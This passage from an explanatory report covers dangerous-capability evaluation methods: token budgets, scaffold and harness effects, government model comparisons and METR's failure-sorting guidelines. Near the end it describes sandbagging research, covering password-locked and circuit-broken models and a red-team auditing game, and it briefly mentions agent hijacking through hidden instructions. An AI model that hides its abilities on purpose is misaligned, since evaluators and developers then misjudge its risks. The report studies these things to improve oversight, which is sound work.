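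These changes affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI previously estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure applied to the same models, this would mean a doubling roughly every three months, though the two estimates cover different periods. The gain also varies by model. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, while the frontier as a whole went from about two hours to 14 hours.

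Progress is less even on individual tasks. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model still has every ability its predecessor showed, even if its average score is much higher.

### Do the curves level off?

Researchers disagree about how long extra tokens keep helping. UK AISI and Irregular found that many older models levelled off quickly, while models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They caution that this may not hold for all software tasks. METR saw little change when it gave Claude Code four times as many tokens.

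*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) argues that scores level off as token budgets increase in every period of model releases, although the budget where they level off has generally grown. The analysis groups published results by tokens used and averages the ten best models in each group. This is weak evidence about any particular model. The models that use the most tokens may just be less efficient, so a plateau across different models doesn't establish that any of them would have stopped improving with a larger budget.

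*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides better evidence of slowing. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and compared the quality of their solutions using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts provide a natural baseline. If one side keeps the best of ten solutions and the other has one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins at odds of ten to one. Ten times as many independent attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points.

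All four systems kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets each gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At those budgets, starting new attempts and keeping the best result would have worked better than continuing the old attempt, provided someone could tell which result was best. This seems to conflict with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models benefit less from splitting the budget. The difference may be due to scale, because their splitting experiment used at most 30 million tokens in total, and a tenth of that can be too little for a hard task.

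Some of the plateaus in McFadyen and colleagues' study may also come from the rule that ended an attempt when the model kept giving the same answer. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on HLE ended this way, and 2% used up the budget. On HealthBench, every attempt did. The curves are flat at high budgets partly because hardly any attempts got that far. The models may have been unable to improve their answers, but a different prompt or scaffold might have kept them working productively. On TerminalBench, where the curves were still rising, 34% of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

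It seems likely that every model's performance on a given set of tasks eventually levels off, at a point that depends heavily on both the model and the tasks. A plateau measured on last year's model is therefore a poor basis for choosing this year's budget, as is a plateau measured on medical questions if the test is about hacking.

### Inference scaling, or just longer tasks?

A rising curve can also mean two things. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models may use more tokens because they are doing bigger jobs, just as a person would need more hours. He reserves "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of having a human do the work.

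Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour. If a model spends $5 on a one-hour task and $50 on a ten-hour task, its costs rise tenfold only because the task is larger, and it still costs 5% as much as the programmer. If the model needs $50 to complete the one-hour task, which it couldn't do for $5, the extra spending is inference scaling, and this can't continue for long before the programmer becomes cheaper. Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models completing larger tasks at a similar cost relative to human labor, though he illustrates this with invented data.

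UK AISI has since found some support for this view. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, the fewest tokens that any model needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The institute's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Results varied a lot around the trend, but the trend explains why an average score can rise smoothly as the token budget grows, since each increase allows models to complete another group of longer tasks.

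Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about inference scaling, replied to Greenblatt that METR's data look different. At low budgets, time horizons seemed to grow much faster than compute, and the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model didn't always need less compute to reach a given horizon. Greenblatt answered that those curves come from cutting long attempts short. An agent that leaves an essential part of the work until late will look useless at a low budget, even if it could have finished a simpler version within that budget. Ord accepted that the curves don't show the best performance possible at each budget.

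UK AISI's curves have the same problem, because the institute also calculates its low-budget scores from longer attempts. A model that had planned for 2.5 million tokens might have managed tasks of more than two hours, in which case the gap between the two horizons is somewhat exaggerated. Evaluators who want to know what an attacker with little money could do should run some attempts with a small token budget from the start and tell the model what the budget is.

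The distinction matters much less for setting the upper budget, because a model capped at 10 million tokens will fail a task that needs 30 million, whichever explanation is right. It matters more for predicting who could afford an attack and for judging whether the next model will need an even larger budget.

UK AISI's July post promised a further paper on breaking down these curves. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be that paper, since it covers the subject and shares two authors with the first study. It argues that the smooth curve is an average of much sharper curves for individual tasks. On any one task, the number of tokens a model needs tends to fall within a fairly narrow range, so success is rare below that range and common above it. Many short attempts therefore can't replace one long one, as in the example of the bug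 that takes 8 million tokens to find.

### What large budgets cost

With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI spent about $10 on an average cyber attempt and less than $60 on the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute or a large developer could afford that, but the cost rises quickly with more models, harder tasks and several setups.

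Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task. With a cap of 5 million tokens, the attempts cost $1 each and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $10. With 20 million tokens, the attempts average $3 and five succeed, so it falls to $6. With 50 million tokens, the attempts average $8 and six succeed, so it rises to $13.33, because most of the additional money goes to attempts that fail anyway.

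UK AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their data, and suggest using the lowest point to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. The lowest point indicates which budget a cost-conscious attacker would choose, but it is less suitable for finding the limit of what a model can do. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens in this example would miss the sixth success. On a task that no model has solved before, one success could be the most important result of the evaluation, even at $60 an attempt.

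Evaluators can also save money by repeating a test only until the result is precise enough. UK AISI has released a tool that does this, which leaves more of the budget for hard tasks. Forecasting from short runs may help too. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models with only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens apiece. But they found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would be able to complete. Short runs could therefore help an evaluator rank models or decide where to spend more, but they can't replace long attempts at the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would probably appear first.

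## Running the same reasoning setup on different models

Evaluators often need to compare models, for example to find out whether a freely downloadable model has caught up with the best commercial ones. They can choose an effort level, scaffold and token budget to suit a single model, but using the same setup for several may handicap some of them, in which case the scores partly reflect the setup.

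### Equal conditions or each model's best

A matched protocol applies the same test setup to every model, while per-model tuning adjusts the setup to get each model's best score. Tuning is closer to what an attacker would do, since they could pick one model and learn to use it well. But if the evaluator tunes one model with more effort or skill than another, that will cause some of the difference in their scores.

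The two approaches can rank the same models differently. Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 cyber tasks, and the developer's capability threshold is 60%. The shared scaffold keeps only the visible text between calls, so it preserves the plans Model A writes in its replies but drops the hidden reasoning where Model B does most of its planning.

| Setup (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
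|---|---|---|
| Shared scaffold | 52% | 44% |
| Scaffold tuned to each model | 55% | 68% |

With the shared scaffold, A leads by eight points and neither model reaches the threshold. With tuned scaffolds, B leads by 13 points and is well past the threshold. A developer deciding on safeguards for B needs the tuned score. A researcher tracking progress over several years might prefer the shared scaffold, but only if it lowers every model's score by about the same amount, which it doesn't here. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a comparable setup doesn't guarantee full elicitation.

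### Effort labels

Setting different models to the same effort label doesn't ensure equal reasoning, because developers attach different amounts of thinking to the same label. McFadyen and colleagues ran all the models in their main experiment at "high effort", which meant "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. They also allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the budget at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, though the best budget for a long cyber task could be quite different.

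The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart to UK AISI, took another approach in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran each model at its highest reasoning level, which was "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek. Comparing models at their highest levels at least has a clear meaning, though the highest level doesn't always give the highest score.

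Even a model's highest reasoning level can be ambiguous, because the developer may use levels it doesn't sell. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes changes that OpenAI made to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. One change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reverting the change.

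### Why equal token budgets aren't equal

Each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If a file of code comes to 8,000 tokens for one model and 10,000 for another, a budget of 10 million tokens lets the first model read and write 25% more text. OpenAI faced a similar problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The official software limited the conversation to 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's own version limited it to 175,000 tokens. A token of ordinary English usually covers several characters, so for that kind of text the token limit would have been much looser. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the two limits were similar in practice because OpenAI's tokeniser turns the game grids into about one token per character, which another developer's tokeniser might not do.

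Evaluators also count tokens differently. UK AISI's budgets in the study by McFadyen and colleagues cover all input, output and reasoning tokens. CAISI uses weighted tokens, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens and reads 100,000 tokens of new material. The software resends the conversation on every call, so the total input comes to 3 million tokens. The weighted count is 50,000 + 23,000 + 60,000 = 133,000, while a simple count gives 3.05 million. For this agent, CAISI's usual limit of 1 million weighted tokens would allow about 23 million tokens by the simple count. Someone who compared that limit with UK AISI's 50 million might think UK AISI's limit was 50 times larger, when it would be about twice as large.

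Some evaluators budget in turns rather than tokens. When UK AISI and Irregular studied larger budgets for cyber tasks, AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A limit on turns favours models that put several commands into each turn.

Prices cause a further problem if the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could afford, because which model is cheaper depends on the task, even when both use the same number of tokens. According to CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input already in the server's cache and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. For a single long question with 200,000 tokens of new input and 100,000 of output, DeepSeek would cost about $0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.60. If an agent used the same amounts but also reread 5 million cached tokens, DeepSeek would cost about $0.77 and GPT-5.4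 mini $0.98.

CAISI compared what each model actually cost to run on tasks that both solved. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. This is more useful than comparing list prices, but it leaves out the money spent on failures and the tasks that only one model could solve, which may matter most for safety.

### Hidden reasoning as a measurement problem

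Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy and harder to compare with others. A scaffold can resend only the text it has. For an open-weight model that the evaluator hosts, this can include all of the model's reasoning. For a closed model, it includes only the visible replies, unless the provider lets the scaffold send back the hidden reasoning without being able to read it. Software that passes visible text to every model can therefore leave out far more reasoning for some models than for others, even though it appears to treat them all the same.

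Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to tune the setup. If an open-weight agent keeps failing because it misunderstands a tool, the evaluator can see this in its reasoning and rewrite the instructions. With a closed model, the evaluator may see only a series of wrong commands and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The evaluator may therefore end up with a better setup for the open model, even after spending equal time on both. The closed model's developer could diagnose the problem from the full reasoning, but an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer to do so.

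If a provider reports that one model used 30,000 reasoning tokens and another 10,000, the evaluator still can't tell whether the first explored three times as many ideas or kept rechecking the same one. A summary of the reasoning doesn't show this either, because its length depends on the summarising model. For a test that affects a safety decision, the developer should give the evaluator the raw reasoning, at least for a sample of failed runs.

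### Context management, prompts and time limits

An agent that fills its context window needs compaction. McFadyen and colleagues used the same method for every model in their main experiment. The software replaced earlier turns with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models. Using the same threshold is fair in one sense, but a model with a much larger window lost detail just as early as the model with the smallest.

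Using each provider's own method avoids that handicap but makes the setups differ. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API, which can retain hidden reasoning and compact long conversations, over its older Chat Completions service. Evaluators who keep using Chat Completions because their software already supports it could miss features the newest models rely on. OpenAI also says it previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped reasoning messages.

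Prompts can favour a model family in the same way. CAISI ran its maths tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a Z.ai prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of high-school competition problems, GLM scored 98.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 97.1%. Without the prompt, GLM would have scored around 89–94%, below both.

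It isn't clear from CAISI's assessment whether the other models got the same prompt. They probably didn't, because the figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek match the ones CAISI published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Using the prompt was still reasonable, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use it too. But the maths comparison looks like one tuned model against several that may not have been tuned.

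Time limits penalise slow models. McFadyen and colleagues note that evaluators typically stop TerminalBench attempts after at most 3.3 hours. In that time, a model can produce about 590,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or about 1.8 million at 150. The difference in speed may come from busy servers or older hardware, which an attacker could overcome by waiting longer.

The effect is worse at high effort. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, sees unresolved timeouts more often at higher reasoning levels, and sometimes has to leave a level out of its results. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per call and reran any attempt that hit the limit. Rerunning an attempt is much better than counting it as a failure, but it can still introduce a small bias, because the replacements will tend to be attempts where the model thought for less time.

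### Changes to a hosted model

A provider can update a hosted model, its safeguards or its servers without changing the name customers use. Outsiders can't easily prove this because they have no access to the weights. The clearest available evidence comes from a case in which the evaluator knew there were two versions. Anthropic gave UK AISI two versions of Mythos Preview, and no model had completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish until the second version did. An evaluator who recorded only the name "Mythos Preview" could have attributed one version's results to the other.

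GPT-6 Astra may be another example. ARC Prize published scores for Astra with reasoning effort set to "none", but according to the Inspect documentation, OpenAI's service rejects such requests. OpenAI may have changed the service or given ARC Prize access that ordinary customers don't have.

CAISI avoids the problem for open-weight models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a compressed format that stores the weights less precisely, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two question-answering benchmarks to rule out a configuration error. It warns that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results. Evaluators can't run closed models on their own servers, so they should at least record the exact version and the test dates.

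### The ARC-AGI-3 case

The best-documented example of a setup changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark outside dangerous-capability testing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar, turn-based, two-dimensional games. The agent gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions, so a high score is not evidence that a model could help with an attack. Human testers could solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people.

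ARC Prize originally gave every model the same system prompt and no custom scaffold. According to the news site The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence without counting the human intelligence used to build task-specific software. This concern was reasonable, because in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

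In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages, and Sol started to lose its record of what it had tried.

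OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar kind of result in its own tests of Astra.

Those September tests used two setups on the benchmark's unpublished Semi-Private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that works the same way for every provider. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game and lets the model decide which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact longer conversations.

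| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

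The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but at max effort the gap is still 36 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level. Across the public and Semi-Private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. On those, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and ARC Prize found its runs about 3.66 times faster. A fixed token budget or time limit would therefore have made the gap even harder to interpret.

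The harness also changed how much reasoning effort appeared to matter. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort level. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other, partly because they were near 100% and had little room to rise. An evaluator using only that harness might conclude that effort hardly matters. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored lower at "low" effort than at "none", but this may be partly chance because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

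The last row suggests that preserving hidden reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement. In that run, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points with effort set to "none". If that setting really turned reasoning off, there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better handling of the visible conversation.

Many readers first saw Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its coverage made this comparison without a caveat, and gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol as the like-for-like figures. The nearest comparison with OpenAI's features turned on is 99.9% for Astra and 38.3% for Sol, but Sol got that score on the public games, in software OpenAI wrote. Astra is far ahead of Sol in both comparisons.

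Large gains may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims that its own software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The two scores may come from different tests, since ARC Prize doesn't release the Semi-Private games and Strands presumably used the public ones.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and that a shared interface allows a consistent comparison. OpenAI recommends evaluating models with the settings used in its own products. Each position suits a different question, but OpenAI's is stronger for dangerous-capability evaluations because any developer who uses its service can use the features, and an attacker would have no reason to turn them off.

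The gap probably won't be the same size in cyber tests. An agent working on a computer can save notes in files and rerun commands to recover what it has forgotten, so losing its earlier reasoning may hurt its performance less. But Astra also wrote notes in the games, in a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, and still did much worse with the Standard harness.

### How the US and UK governments compare models

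Government comparisons are more relevant to dangerous capabilities because several include cyber tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. It added ExploitBench when it assessed GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The table shows how they set up the agent tests.

| Model assessed | Reasoning | Budget for agent tasks | Source |
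|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top level for each model | 1M weighted tokens, or 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Maximum thinking for GLM, with earlier reasoning preserved | Same, plus 300 messages per task on ExploitBench | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Not specified | 100M tokens and 10 attempts on The Last Ones | UK AISI and CAISI |

In the first two comparisons, CAISI mixed the two approaches. It kept the ReAct scaffold and the weighted budgets the same across models on most agent tasks, but used the developer's recommended context length, sampling settings and system prompt for the open-weight model. This is a sensible compromise, since a wrong sampling setting can damage a model's output for reasons unrelated to its ability.

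CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind. CAISI found the larger gap mainly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two whose questions weren't public. The choice of benchmarks is a plausible explanation for the difference, but CAISI's ReAct scaffold could also have contributed. CAISI checked its configuration by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That match shows that the model was running properly, but not that the scaffold suited it on long agent tasks.

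The token budget could bias the estimate in the other direction. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often benefit more from large budgets. If the leading US models would gain more than DeepSeek from extra tokens, a tight limit makes the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI would need to run at least one agent benchmark with a much larger budget to find out.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran these tests with the US models' system-level safeguards switched off, but it didn't use versions without refusal training. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, so refusals probably had little effect on its score.

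*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average alone doesn't show and a single attempt would probably have missed.

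The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Limits on access can prevent evaluators from running the same tests on every model, whatever reasoning settings they choose.

UK AISI's own comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. UK AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models and thinks its setup probably understates their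 abilities slightly, so the real gap may be a little smaller.

### Remedies

The most useful remedy is to run both kinds of test. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. An evaluator with a dangerous-capability battery could run every task with a shared setup, then rerun the tasks closest to the threshold with a setup tuned to the model. The shared run allows comparisons over time, and the evaluator would then compare the better of the two scores with the threshold. A large difference between the scores suggests that the shared setup no longer suits current models.

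Tuned runs are easier to compare if each model gets the same amount of tuning. One good way to do this comes from CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in emails or documents mislead an agent. CAISI tried the same 31 public attacks on each model, used a development set to pick the most effective one for each task and route of attack, and then measured its success on separate test cases. A capability evaluator could do the same with a dozen combinations of scaffold, prompt and effort level. Every model would get the same number of trials, and the separate test tasks would prevent a lucky result during tuning from inflating the final score.

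A fixed set of configurations can still favour one model family. UK AISI describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", so a dozen configurations that worked well for last year's OpenAI models may include none that works well for a new Chinese one. Evaluators could let each developer add its own configuration, as CAISI in effect did with Z.ai's prompt. They shouldn't rely on that alone, because a developer may be content with a low score on cyberattacks even if it wants a high one on maths.

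Equal effort is also the wrong stopping rule for a safety decision, because an attacker who has chosen a model won't limit their tuning to the effort spent on other models. Near a threshold, the evaluator should keep tuning until further changes stop raising the score, even if this makes the comparison with other models less equal.

Testing at several budgets makes the results depend less on any single choice of budget. The Decoder reports that UK AISI now does this with frontier models. If one model leads at every budget, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on how the evaluator counted tokens. If the models' performance curves cross, no single ranking holds at every budget, and the evaluator should report where they cross. Recording cost as well as tokens also helps, with new input, cached input and output listed separately so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

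Finally, evaluators can publish the configuration. ARC Prize releases its testing code, files listing the model name, reasoning level and token limits, and replays of its ARC-AGI-3 runs. A general policy can't replace these records because actual runs may depart from it. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a single run at $10,000, but all 12 of the Astra runs cost more than that. Dangerous-capability evaluators often can't release their tasks or transcripts, but they can usually disclose the model version, test dates, effort level, scaffold, treatment of earlier reasoning, time limits and active safeguards.

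Such details would help explain even small discrepancies. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench (standard error 0.9 points) in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 about two weeks later. The ranking is the same with either figure, but without both configurations a reader can't tell whether the difference came from a change in setup or from chance.

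## Telling a real limit from a poorly run test

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have run the test badly. The best evidence of which happened is usually the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results it got. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for reading transcripts and correcting scores accordingly. METR wrote them for autonomy tests, but most of the advice applies to any agent test.

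### METR's procedure

The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work first. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for tuning the setup and a separate test set for the final score.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. The model should already follow instructions and use tools competently. The evaluator gives it the best available scaffold, with at least chain-of-thought reasoning, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses whichever scores highest.

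Next, the evaluator runs the model on the development set, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a broken tool, has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability, and one fix works on nearly every task. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix could cause problems on other tasks.

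| Kind of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Look for a general fix, or decide to patch each case | Leave it as a failure, or patch it if that was the decision |

The evaluator keeps tuning until no spurious failures remain on the development set. By then they should also have addressed every major type of failure, or at least the top five if new types keep emerging. They run the test set only after this tuning is finished, and treat its failures as the table describes.

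To check the elicitation, the evaluator applies the whole procedure to a reference model, such as GPT-4, and sees whether the score is reasonable. If the development score is far above the test score, the tuning may have fitted the development tasks too closely. If the model often fails even easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. Finally, the evaluator explains every test run that fell short of full marks and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

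METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Three failed runs

Three invented transcripts show how the sorting works. Suppose an agent has 2 million tokens for each task.

In the first case, the agent has to fix a script that sends out a library's overdue notices. It finds the faulty line, describes the right correction and asks the user to approve the change. No user is present, so the run ends with the script still broken. This is a spurious failure that anyone reading the transcript can spot without knowing how to program. Telling the agent in the prompt that nobody will reply should prevent it on almost any task, so the evaluator adds that sentence and reruns the task.

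In the second, the agent has to match a year of a bakery's deliveries to its invoices. It calculates each total twice and rereads its notes before starting a new month. Its work is correct through September, and then it runs out of tokens. METR uses this kind of failure as an example of a tradeoff. Telling the agent to check less might let it finish the year, but could cause careless mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can look for a better balance on the development set and accept the failures that remain, or patch such cases individually.

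The bakery run could also belong to a different category. If someone typed 2 million when they meant 20 million, the failure is spurious because a bug caused it. METR would also call it spurious if the agent could tell that its method was too slow for the budget and used it anyway. But if the agent misjudges how much of its budget tasks need in both directions, rushing some and spending too long on others, METR counts that as a real failure. Evaluators often have to read several transcripts to tell which category applies. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, classifying the failure matters less than rerunning the task with a larger budget, which should show whether the agent can finish the last three months.

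In the third, the agent has to explain why a greenhouse's humidity readings drift. Its tools work and it has half its tokens left. It plots the data, and the error clearly follows the temperature. But the agent blames the sensor's age, then the wiring, and submits an explanation that contradicts its plot. A hint to consider temperature would probably help, but only on this task. This is a real failure, so the evaluator doesn't try to fix it.

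Sorting the failures can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent passes 11 of 20 tasks, for a raw score of 55%. Of the nine failures, four look like the library run, three like the bakery run and two like the greenhouse run. If the four library-type runs succeed after the fix, the score is 75%, and if the three bakery-type runs also succeed with a larger budget, it is 90%. With a threshold of 70%, the developer would decide differently based on the raw score than on either corrected score.

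METR lets evaluators count a spurious failure as a success. This takes little work but may overstate the agent's ability, because the agent might have failed later for another reason. Rerunning the task is better when practical. METR also warns evaluators against choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total. An outside reviewer can check for this by reading the transcripts if each failed run comes with a summary of what went wrong.

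### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

An evaluator who has fixed every visible problem still can't be sure they have found the model's best performance. But they can test their elicitation method on a model whose best performance is already known. Researchers make such models by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned capable models on two kinds of example:

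training data = {(question, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + question + password, strong answer)}

The weak answers came from a much less capable model. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the model's hidden ability without the password, and compared the resulting score with its score when it had the password.

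On tasks that required long answers, such as coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. On a task that required explaining mistakes in code, performance improved quickly but never reached the level the model showed with the password.

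The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model's scores stayed well below its best, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3's abilities in cyber and weapons-related domains by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

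They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and then training on its 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but worked less well in maths, where the locked model so rarely produced a right answer that there was little to reward.

Later researchers have tried to make the hidden abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one such design, the circuit-broken model. This is a password-locked model further trained so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing. The assumption is that this makes the ability harder to elicit.

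Test models are more useful when their hidden abilities are hard to recover. If an ability is easy to recover, success may show only that it was poorly hidden, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues. Its survey of earlier work found that prompting and further training easily recovered abilities hidden only by a password or an instruction to underperform. But the ability must still exist in the model, or the evaluator would be trying to recover something that training had erased.

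METR's guidelines suggest running the entire evaluation on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. METR didn't think this needed to be a firm requirement, but it seems worthwhile for a new set of tests because it tests the evaluators' judgment as well as their software.

### Unlocking an ability is easier than proving that a model hid it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise at UK AISI that tested whether evaluators could identify models that underperform. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless they saw a password, and the other three were benign. To confuse the evaluators, the red team could give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their accuracy.

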